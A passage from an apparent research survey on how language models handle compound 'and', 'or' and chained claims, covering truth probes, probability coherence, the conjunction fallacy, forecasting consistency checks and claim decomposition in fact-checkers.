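Centring the data can hide this failure. Researchers often subtract the average state so that the cut-off sits at zero. If they do this separately for each set, zero corresponds to that set's average tally, which is 1.41 for "and" and 0.59 for "or". With these two cut-offs, the tally happens to judge every statement correctly. *Truth is Universal* also centred each set on its own average when it searched for new directions, so that search could not have distinguished a tally from the truth of the whole.

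A badly placed cut-off can also cause errors in practice. The probe in *Truth is Universal* ranked single statements about cities perfectly but misclassified about 200 of the 1,496. All of these were false statements classified as true, because the cut-off the probe had learned from other topics was too low.

Research on how truth directions arise gives some reason to think that probes tally the true parts of a joined statement. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict the text that followed. To predict text this way, a model needs an estimate of how reliable the text has been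 so far. A sentence with one true part and one false part is half reliable, whether "and" or "or" joins them. The study did not test joined statements, so applying its findings to them is only conjecture.

A better test would join the same pairs of parts with both "and" and "or". Researchers would train the probe only on single statements, fix its cut-off before seeing any joined ones, and mix the two forms without centring them separately. They would then report accuracy for each row of the table. A probe that only counted true parts would be right on exactly half of the statements with one true part.

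All three rows matter because when exactly one part is true, the word "or" is enough to determine the answer. The probe should be trained on single statements because one trained on joined statements could learn to add a point to the tally whenever it detects "or". A cut-off between 1 and 2 would then judge every statement correctly, but the probe would be combining the parts instead of the model. Claims of the form "exactly one of these is true" would be harder to judge this way. They are false when the tally is 0 or 2, so no single cut-off separates the true claims from the false ones.

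### Where truth directions break down

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, April 2026) includes tasks close to this last kind, but it tests only "and", not "or". It covers four models from the Llama and Gemma families, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. Poulis et al. trained a separate linear probe at every layer for each of nine tasks, then also tested each probe on the other tasks.

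The table's last column shows the share of the total variation in Llama 3.1 8B's layer 25 states that lies along the task's own truth direction.

| Task | Example | Share along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| One negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| Two facts with "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3.3% |
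| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany | 1.1% |
| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

Probes can detect truth even when it accounts for a small share of the variation. They separated true from false sums with one operation well, although truth accounted for only 1% of the variation there. Truth's share was largest for "and" statements, and probes trained on single facts transferred to them easily. For this model, an "and" of two well-known facts is within the limit.

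Probes had an AUROC of about 1 on the two-city task, which a model can solve by checking whether both cities are in the country. Performance dropped sharply with three cities, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. A probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82 on it, but one trained on the two-city task reached only 0.57 on the five-city task. Similarly, arithmetic probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

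Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts and break down when a model must compute and store intermediate results. To evaluate (37 + 15) − 4, the model must find 52 before it can subtract 4, much as it must find the bridge entity to judge a chained claim. The study includes no chained claims about facts, but its arithmetic results suggest that truth probes would be less reliable on them than on "and" statements.

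A tally would produce the same limit in the counting tasks. A model can judge whether two cities are both in France by treating the claim as likelier to be true the more of them are. This fails for the claim that exactly two cities on a longer list are in France, which becomes false again if a third one is. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that these models count badly.

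Poulis and colleagues cannot tell whether a lower AUROC reflects a model's wrong conclusions or a truth direction that doesn't match those conclusions, because they did not examine the models' answers. They scored probes against the facts, so a model that miscounted would lower the AUROC even if its truth direction perfectly matched its conclusion. They also acknowledge that their harder statements are longer, and that a model could represent truth in a form that a linear probe at the final token misses.

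### The effect of the layer and the instructions

The choice of layer can reverse a probe's verdicts. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on single facts was nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onward in Llama 3.1 8B. On negated facts, it had an AUROC of about 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning it ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

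At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general truth direction explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the other. *Truth is Universal* used layer 12 of a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two directions it describes as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

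The truth direction a probe finds also depends on the instructions around a statement. The researchers compared statements on their own with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For single facts, negated facts and "and" statements, the truth directions from the two versions were almost at right angles, so a probe trained on one version could fail on the other. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements.

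Instructions also helped probes transfer from arithmetic to facts. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to the three simple factual tasks when the model was given bare statements, but averaged 0.96 when it was told to assess them. Probes trained on simple facts did not transfer well to counting with any instruction.

### Neighbouring sentences

In a joined claim, each part is also context for the next. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues tested how such context affects probes. They placed a premise before the statement they probed. For example, the premise that four children are playing in water came before the claim that the children are wet. They then negated the premise, replaced it with an unrelated one or with random characters, or removed it. They tested two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo 7B.

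The probes' scores generally changed with the premise, as they should when it bears on the claim, but they often changed with premises that should have made no difference. Moving the model's representation of the premise along the truth direction also changed the score of the later statement. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it draws inferences from earlier text. This effect is better evidence than accurate scores alone that the direction plays a role in combining claims.

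Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how background text changes the truth direction. They prompted models to support and to refute each statement, both with and without background text. In each condition, they took the difference between the model's internal states for the true and false responses, then compared the two differences. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, these were almost at right angles in the early layers and much more alike in the middle layers, but they never fully matched. Background text usually made the difference larger. Text that contradicted what the model had learned changed the direction of the difference more than text that agreed.

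These measurements come from a model that is about to argue a position, so they may not apply exactly to one that is only reading a sentence. But together with the results on irrelevant premises, they are a reason not to probe the truth of each part inside a joined sentence. A probe's score at the end of "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Poland" may depend on the claim about Paris even if the researcher wants to test only the claim about Dortmund.

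### When to probe the parts

Researchers usually test a probe only on single statements, and in that case probing the parts of a claim is safer than probing the whole. The researcher puts each part in a separate prompt, in the same format as the training statements, and combines the probe's verdicts using the rule for "and" or "or". The researcher also replaces pronouns with the words they refer to, so "or that it means 'seven'" becomes the full statement that *carne* means "seven".

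With two parts, this loses little accuracy. Suppose a probe judges each part correctly 94% of the time, about the rate that *Truth is Universal* reports for new topics, and its errors are independent. On the balanced sets in the table of tallies, the combined verdict would be right about 92% of the time, compared with 79% for a tally with one cut-off. The advantage shrinks as claims gain parts, because the probe can misjudge each one. A cut-off that is wrong for the topic would lower accuracy more than independent errors would, because it pushes the errors on all the parts in the same direction.

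The case for splitting a claim and probing each part is strongest when the claim involves counting. A probe that is right about single cities 99% of the time would get all five cities right in 95% of lists, and the researcher could do the counting. Probing the whole claim makes sense only if the probe has passed a test with mixed forms and a fixed cut-off, or if the researcher wants to know how the model itself judges the whole claim. Verdicts on the parts cannot show this, and it is disputed whether even a probe of the whole claim detects a belief.

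Chained claims don't allow the same choice, because someone must first write the bridge entity into the second component. The probe is then applied to a statement that isn't in the original claim.

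## Verdicts and probabilities for parts and wholes

Researchers can ask a model about A, about B, and about "A and B" or "A or B", then check whether the answers are consistent, all without reading the model's internal state. Because they compare the model's answers only with each other, they don't need to know which answers are right, only which combinations are consistent. More combinations are consistent than one might expect.

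### The limits that coherence sets

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability theory. For an "and" claim, this requires

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper limit holds because the whole can be true only when each part is. The lower limit holds because the whole fails only when at least one part fails, and the chance of that is at most the two chances of failure added together. The matching rule for "or" is

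max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)).

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.7. Its probability for "A and B" must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and its probability for "A or B" between 0.8 and 1. Where each falls in its range depends on how A and B are related. If they are independent, the values are 0.56 and 0.94. In every case, P(A and B) and P(A or B) must add up to P(A) + P(B), which is 1.5 here.

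Someone who breaks these rules can lose money whatever happens. Suppose a gambler gives A a probability of 0.8 but "A and B" a probability of 0.9. The gambler would then pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A and B are both true, and would sell for 80 cents a ticket worth a dollar if A is true. These trades leave the gambler down 10 cents with no way to win it back, because whenever the first ticket pays a dollar, the gambler owes a dollar on the second. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use Dutch books in *From Prompts to Posteriors* to test whether a model's stated probabilities are coherent.

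Chained claims have different limits. Let A be "Johansson was born in 1984" and B be "the United States hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics". If both are true, then the United States hosted the Games in her birth year, so the lower limit still applies. But the chained claim could also be true if A is false, since the United States also hosted the Games in 1996. With the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the chained claim must have a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The upper limit is 0.9 because the chained claim is false whenever A is true and B is false, which has a probability of at least 0.1. A model can therefore coherently assign a chained claim a higher probability than either component, but it can't do so for an "and" claim.

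### Accepting every part and rejecting the whole

If ten independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A model that answers "true" whenever a claim is more likely than not will therefore accept each of the ten and reject their conjunction without making a mistake.

Philosophers have two well-known puzzles about such cases. David Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, imagined a writer who believes every statement in a new book but also believes that the book contains errors, because the writer's earlier books did. Makinson argued that the writer is rational, even though these beliefs cannot all be true. Henry Kyburg (1961), in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief*, posed what became the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it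 seems reasonable to accept that any given ticket will lose. But one ticket is certain to win. Kyburg rejected the principle that anyone who accepts two claims must also accept their conjunction.

The probabilities are coherent in both puzzles, and the conflict appears only when someone converts them into verdicts of "true" and "false". A model's verdicts can also conflict when its probabilities are coherent, so only some patterns of verdicts prove that the probabilities are incoherent. The table assumes that the model says "true" whenever it gives a claim a probability above 0.5.

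| Verdict on the parts | Verdict on the whole | Can the probabilities be coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | "A and B" false | yes, if P(A) + P(B) is at most 1.5 |
| A false | "A and B" true | never |
| A false, B false | "A or B" true | yes, if P(A) + P(B) is more than 0.5 |
| A true | "A or B" false | never |

The first row shows the pattern counted in the compositionality gap when a claim joins two true parts. The preface paradox doesn't justify this pattern for well-known facts, because a model that assigns 99% probability to Paris being in France and 99% to Dortmund being in Germany must assign at least 98% to both together. The defence is much stronger when the parts are uncertain or the list is long. With ten claims, rejecting the whole is incoherent only if their probabilities average more than 95%.

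### Consistent verdicts from a model that always says "true"

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, use a stricter standard based only on verdicts. They count a model as consistent if its verdict on a combined claim follows logically from its verdicts on the parts. They built claims with "not", "and" and "or" from facts in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, and gave the models relevant facts to consult. They found that existing models lacked logical consistency, especially on more complex formulas, and used fine-tuning to improve it.

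A consistency rate means little without an accuracy rate. A model that calls every claim and every combination of claims true is perfectly consistent on "and" and "or", because two true parts make both combinations true. On a set of claims that is half true and half false, it would still be wrong half the time. This yes-bias can completely hide the gap between a model's answers on the parts and its verdict on the whole. Training that corrects the bias could even make the model less consistent for a while, as it starts to distinguish some true claims from false ones.

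Asking a model about both a claim and its negation can expose a bias toward answering "true". The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

The survey also describes a failure on a chained claim. Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, but denied that a magpie has wings. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests for such failures systematically. When a model accepted both premises, such as "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird", the researchers checked whether it also accepted the conclusion. This measure applies the compositionality gap formula to yes/no questions. It has the same weakness, because the consistent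 answer to the conclusion is always "yes", so a model that answers "yes" to everything scores 100%. The paper also includes a contrapositive version, which tests reasoning from a false conclusion back to a false premise.

### Forecasts about future events

Probabilities give a finer test than verdicts, and forecasting questions naturally call for them. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions from prediction markets and news articles, linked them logically, and asked a model about each one separately. The checks included the limits for "and" and "or" given above. Another check, Consequence, requires Q to be at least as probable as P if P implies Q.

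They measured each violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They counted a violation only if it was at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The table gives results for o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, and the correlation between violations and forecasting error across all the forecasters that did better than chance. The error measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A positive correlation means that forecasters with worse violations also made worse forecasts.

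| Check | Violations by o1-mini, market / news questions | Correlation with forecasting error, market / news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for "and" | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| Limits for "or" | 48% / 48% | 0.14 / −0.24 |
| Consequence | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| "And" and "or" add up to the parts | 65% / 57% | 0.20 / 0.02 |
| Same question reworded | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |

The last row shows that o1-mini's forecasts for two wordings of the same question differed by more than the threshold over half the time. Much of its inconsistency on "and" and "or" may therefore be noise in its forecasts, similar to noisy recall. It violated the "and" limits less often than it contradicted itself on paraphrases because the limits allow a range of answers, while a paraphrase allows only one.

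That does not explain why "or" did so much worse than "and". For any two probabilities, the permitted ranges for "and" and "or" are equally wide. With 0.8 and 0.7, both are 0.2 wide. One possible reason is that many of the forecasts were low. If A has a probability of 0.2 and B has 0.1, "A and B" must lie between 0 and 0.1, so a model can only go wrong by answering too high. "A or B" must lie between 0.2 and 0.3, so a model can answer too low or too high. If this is right, the difference comes partly from the questions, and questions about likely events would reverse it. The model could also be worse at "or", as some of the truth probes were.

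Violations of the "and" limits were associated with worse forecasts in both sets of questions, but violations of the "or" limits barely predicted error. The best predictor was violations of a conditional probability check, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. These figures come from only a small group of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both forecasting and consistency. Adjusting a model's forecasts to pass one check did not reliably make them more accurate.

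A forecaster can also pass consistency checks with uninformative answers. One that answers 50% to every question satisfies the limits for "and", "or" and Consequence, and its probabilities for "A and B" and "A or B" have the same sum as its probabilities for A and B. But it fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives a similar example for questions with three possible labels, in which a system that always gives a label a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3 passes every test in the study.

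### The conjunction fallacy

People often break the upper limit for "and". In a puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Many people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This is called the conjunction fallacy. It belongs to the second row of the table of verdicts, so it is an error whatever the cut-off.

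Early tests found that language models share human weaknesses of this kind. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) reported in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that the models' judgments often departed from probability theory in systematic, human-like ways. The Linda puzzle is now a poor test because it has appeared in so many texts that a model may remember the answer.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) shows how much a model's answer can depend on the version of the puzzle. It tests Jev, a model that chooses between options and gives each a probability. Jev had to say whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. It answered correctly all 500 times on the original version and incorrectly all 500 times on an edited version with the same logical structure. Swapping the order of the options never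 changed Jev's choice, but on the original version it lowered the average probability Jev gave the right answer from about 94% to 87%.

If Jev had applied the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than its parts, the edit would have made no difference. Jev may have recognised the original puzzle instead. But the test repeated one question 500 times, so the result shows that Jev's success on the puzzle was fragile, not how often Jev commits the fallacy in general.

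Familiarity with a puzzle can also make a model's answers worse. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses a changed version of the Linda puzzle, which states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and then asks whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the movement. The text gives the answer, and neither option is a conjunction, but the study lists the solution by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, among its examples of answers contaminated by the original puzzle.

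Results are better on less famous questions. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) used 50 items to test whether models gave "A and B" a higher probability than A. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, did so on 0% to 10% of items. The same models did much worse on a related task, in which their probability for an outcome had to keep rising or falling as the evidence for or against it got stronger. They failed 27% to 47% of the time.

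Even the low rate is weak evidence that these models combine probabilities well. If A has a probability of 0.8, any answer from 0 to 0.8 for "A and B" passes. A model that always gave "A and B" a slightly lower probability than A, ignoring B, would never commit the fallacy.

### Cut-offs, wording and a lean towards "yes"

Whether a gap appears can depend on the cut-off for accepting a claim. Suppose a model gives two independent claims probabilities of 0.7 each and correctly gives their conjunction 0.49. With a cut-off of 0.5 it accepts both parts and rejects the whole, but with a cut-off of 0.45 it accepts all three. Verdicts can also hide incoherent probabilities. If a model gives two claims 0.9 each and their conjunction 0.55, its probabilities are incoherent, because the conjunction must be at least 0.8. A test that records only verdicts would miss this error, since all three answers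 are "true" with either cut-off.

A yes-bias affects probabilities differently from verdicts. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.5 for "A and B". These are just coherent, because the probability of the conjunction cannot be lower than the sum of the parts' probabilities minus 1, which is 0.5. If something in the prompt raises every answer by 0.05, this lower limit rises by 0.10 to 0.60, but the model's answer for the conjunction rises only to 0.55. The model then seems to underrate the whole, even though the bias raised all three answers equally.

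Biases of this size are common. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the probability of success in an everyday scenario and, separately, for the probability of failure. Under their formula, GPT-5.4's two answers added up to 110% on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to about 92%. These totals are at least as good a measure of a lean towards whatever the question proposes as they are of optimism, which is how Cho and Koshiyama interpret totals above 100%. A model that overrated success and underrated failure by the same amount would have a total of exactly 100%, while one that overrated both would count as an optimist. When the scenario stated a probability, every model repeated it accurately, so the problem arises when a model has to estimate the probability itself.

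Asking about a claim and its negation can reveal a lean towards "yes", but the negation may itself cause errors. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote logic problems and checked whether a model's answers stayed consistent. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86% of problems in propositional logic, which deals with words like "and", "or" and "not", but on only 50% of those with nested negations ("it is not the case that X is not Y"). A failed negation check can therefore mean that the model leaned towards "yes" or that it mishandled the negation.

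### Frontier models in late 2026

The best test of current models, reported in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), separates changes in a model's answers caused by wording from lasting disagreement between its answers on the parts and the whole. Potash gave seven models short sets of records and asked for probabilities that depended on a fact the records didn't state. Some items paired a claim made of several sub-claims, linked by a bridge entity, with reports about the sub-claims from sources of varying reliability. The names were invented, so the models could not answer from memory.

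In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability of the whole claim X, the probability of an unstated fact z (for example, that the sub-claim about the bridge entity is true), and the probability of X with z true and with z false. The answers should satisfy

P(X) = P(z) × P(X given z) + P(not z) × P(X given not z).

Unlike the limits for "and", this equation permits only one answer. For example, a model might give the bridge sub-claim a probability of 0.8, and give the whole claim 0.7 if the sub-claim is true and 0 if it is false. To be consistent, its direct answer on the whole claim has to be 0.56.

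The table gives the mismatch, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the one rebuilt from the parts. A mismatch of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to measure how much of the mismatch persisted across them. The figure for this persistent part gives extra weight to large mismatches, so it can exceed the average mismatch.

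| Model | Average mismatch | Persistent mismatch | Wording noise | Average error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

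The two most coherent models each had an average mismatch of less than 2 percentage points. GLM and Gemini had the same average mismatch, but GLM's came mostly from answers that changed with the wording. Averaging answers across several wordings would therefore remove much of GLM's mismatch but leave most of Gemini's. Only GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku had a mismatch clearly above zero that would remain after averaging.

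Claims with linked sub-claims were much harder than other items. When the records described reliability in words instead of numbers, the average mismatch on these claims reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A mismatch of 0.80 is the difference between 50% and 69%. The verbal descriptions alone were not the main problem, because the same two models had mismatches of only 0.08 and 0.11 on fault-diagnosis problems that also used them.

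Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than their answers about the parts implied, as in the conjunction fallacy, while Gemini tended to give it a lower one.

A large mismatch between a model's direct answer and the one rebuilt from its answers on the parts was a useful warning of error. Within every model, the direct answer's error tended to be larger when the mismatch was larger (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the mismatch can't be used to tell which answer is more accurate. Where Gemini's two answers differed most, the rebuilt one was closer to the truth 64% of the time, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the rebuilt answer had the larger average error. Both answers can also be wrong when the mismatch is small. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average mismatch,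 so its answers about the parts and the whole often shared the same mistake.

The models in these results reasoned before each answer, using between about 400 and 17,000 tokens on average. Models that reasoned for longer were not more coherent. Filbry and colleagues report that models generally violate the rules for updating probabilities when they cannot reason first, but improve drastically when they can reason and run code. The two findings are compatible, because some reasoning may help a great deal even if more adds little. But Potash tested the models only with reasoning, so the test doesn't show how far apart their answers would be if they had to reply at once.

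## What is gained by asking about the parts first

When a model's direct verdict on a claim conflicts with its answers about the parts, anyone who wants to know whether the claim is true has to choose between them. Decomposition relies on the parts. For a chained claim such as "The performer of 'Imagine' married Yoko Ono", it takes four steps:

1. Split the claim into "Who performed 'Imagine'?" and "Did that person marry Yoko Ono?"
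2. Get an answer to the first question and write it, John Lennon, into the second.
3. Get an answer to the second question.
4. Derive the verdict on the claim from the answers.

A joined claim needs no second step. A model, a person or a program can do each step, and who does which varies between studies. If a person writes the questions, they have already worked out how the parts of the claim fit together, and the model only has to look things up. If a program applies a fixed rule at the end, the verdict can be right even when the model would have drawn the wrong conclusion. A more accurate verdict therefore shows that the procedure as a whole succeeded, but not whether the model believes the verdict.

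### Two documents in two languages

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, the model does the last step itself. Each prompt contains a two-hop question and the two documents needed to answer it. For example, one question is about the government post held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second gives her post, chief of protocol. The researchers translated the questions and documents from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, so that the two documents could be in different languages. They removed questions that the models could answer from one document alone. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Google released in 2025.

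The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct answer. Putting the first document in a different language from the question lowered the score by only 0.8 points on average across the models, while doing the same to the second document lowered it by 8.5 points. The larger drop resembles the trouble models have with the second hop in latent reasoning, but it may have a simpler cause. The model has to translate its answer from the second document, but it never has to write down the bridge entity from the first.

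The researchers also asked the two sub-questions separately. Their headline figure is that Gemma answered both correctly in up to 18% of the cases where it got the two-hop question wrong. Because this is a share of wrong two-hop answers, not of all questions or of those with both parts right, it is not comparable with the gaps in earlier sections. The 18% comes from Chinese questions with Chinese documents. With documents in other languages, the highest share was 11%, for English questions. So in at least 82% of its wrong two-hop answers, Gemma also got at least one sub-question wrong, and combining the parts better could not have fixed those by itself.

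The opposite pattern was more common. For Chinese questions with documents in other languages, 33% of the correct two-hop answers came with a wrong answer to the first sub-question alone. The model was probably not just guessing, because the first document still influenced these answers and adding documents on similar topics made the model do much worse. Some of the wrong first answers may have been right but in the wrong language, which happened more often with Chinese questions when the documents were in other languages. Either way, decomposition would have carried a bad bridge entity into the second sub-question, although the model's direct answer was correct.

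A three-stage prompt tests whether decomposition helps. The model answers the first sub-question, then the second, which has the model's first answer written into it. It then answers the original question with both sub-questions and their answers in the prompt. On questions where Gemma had answered the parts correctly but the original question wrongly, the average score rose from 7.16 to 39.77. Asking the model to "think step by step" helped less. The starting score was low partly because the test included only questions the model had already got wrong.

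A score of 39.77 is also surprisingly low. In these cases Gemma had already answered the second sub-question correctly, and that answer is the answer to the whole question, so a program that copied it should have scored close to 100. When the researchers replaced Gemma's intermediate answers with correct ones, the score on these cases hardly changed, so errors in those answers cannot explain the shortfall. Much of the loss seems to occur in the last step, when Gemma gives its final answer.

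On the full set of questions, supplying correct intermediate answers helped much more, because the model's own answers were often wrong there. Even without those supplied answers, the three-stage prompt beat step-by-step reasoning in every language. A working system would have to write its own sub-questions, but here they came from the dataset, so the researchers call the method a diagnostic upper bound.

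### When splitting helps a fact-checker

In automatic fact-checkers, a language model splits a text into short claims, a search engine finds evidence for each, a checker scores each claim against the evidence, and a formula combines the scores. The benefit of splitting has been hard to establish. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checker of the same name, found that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4, had mixed effects on specialised checkers, and multiplied the cost by two to four.

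*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024; published at NAACL 2025) tries to explain such results. It compares three ways of splitting a text with leaving it whole. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. VeriScore looks for verifiable claims, while FactScore splits as finely as it can and produces the most parts. Wice falls between them on the first two kinds of text.

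| Texts | Checker | Left whole | VeriScore | Wice | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |
| Bing Chat answers | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6% | 54.2% | 55.9% | 49.6% |

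The largest effects in the table are losses. The gains are about two points and could be due to chance, since the ChatGPT set contains only 184 answers.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. A checker is more accurate on simple claims, but every split and every search can go wrong. Suppose a weak checker is right about 60% of whole texts and 80% of simple claims, and errors from searching and splitting spoil 5% of verdicts on whole texts and 20% of verdicts on split ones. Splitting then raises its accuracy from 57% to 64%. A strong checker that goes from 85% to 90% would instead drop from 81% to 72%. (These numbers are only an illustration, because the study did not measure the two kinds of error.)

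The best support for the trade-off comes from a test by Hu and colleagues, who joined one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o divide each text into a fixed number of parts. They measured F1, which combines the share of supported texts that a checker accepts with the share of accepted texts that are supported. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 when left whole to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 when left whole to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. They advise using no more parts than the text has sentences. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise reports that checkers did not do best on the parts from a standard splitting method, and describes a small model trained to choose how finely to split for a given checker.

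F1 can also make splitting look better than it is. On the ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck's F1 rose from 48% to 68% with FactScore, but its balanced accuracy, which measures how well it tells supported answers from unsupported ones, did not improve. Its precision and recall imply that it accepted more answers of both kinds, going from 38% to 81% of the supported answers and from 25% to 68% of the unsupported ones.

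The formula that combines the scores may be partly responsible. Strict logic would reject a text if any part failed, but one mistake by the checker could then cause a good text to be rejected. Hu and colleagues instead took the harmonic mean of the scores and accepted anything above 0.5. If eight parts score 0.95 and a false ninth part scores 0.2, the mean is 0.67 and the text passes. With only two parts, scoring 0.95 and 0.2, the mean is 0.33 and the text fails. A text with a false part can therefore pass if it has enough other parts that score well. If a checker gives more extreme scores, a good text can fail, because one mistaken 0.01 among nine parts lowers the mean to 0.08. This might be why GPT-4o-mini went from accepting 79% of the supported answers to accepting 47% of them.

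### What goes wrong in the split

To find errors in the splits themselves, Hu and colleagues looked at texts that the checker judged correctly when they were whole and wrongly once they were split. They describe four types of error:

- **Omission.** A claim gave Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron as the reason why France cancelled 183 Pakistani citizens' visas and deported 118 people. The split kept the visas and the deportations but lost the reason.
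- **Ambiguity.** A sentence about the discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium became several claims about "the bacterium", with nothing to identify which one.
- **Over-decomposition.** An answer about a Russian fighter jet yielded "I am an AI language model" as a claim to check.
- **Altered meaning.** The false claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund became four true denials, such as "Marcos did not found the World Bank". A checker that correctly accepts all four will pass the false original.

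GPT-4o then classified a larger set of errors and agreed with human judgement on 83% of a sample of 100. FactScore over-split much more often, while VeriScore tended to leave things out.

When a model reviewed and rewrote FactScore's splits of the ChatGPT answers to fix these errors, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its 65.3% on whole answers. But the reviewing model could also leave a text unsplit, so some of the gain may come from splitting less.

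Serious errors were rare in a more recent system. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 splits. Eleven had problems, and five of those slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the faulty splits changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. Such errors have little effect on a score that averages over many claims, but an altered meaning can reverse a true or false verdict on a single claim.

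### Who supplies the evidence and the verdicts on the parts

A good split can still fail if the evidence does not match the parts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* tested this on 399 complex rumours from Twitter, which the researchers had split into 1,169 parts. People marked the evidence for each part and judged whether the part was true, false or unverified. Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, then gave a verdict on each whole rumour.

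| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with their own evidence and people's verdicts | 0.627 |
| Parts with their own evidence and Qwen's verdicts | 0.596 |
| Parts with their own evidence and no verdicts | 0.549 |
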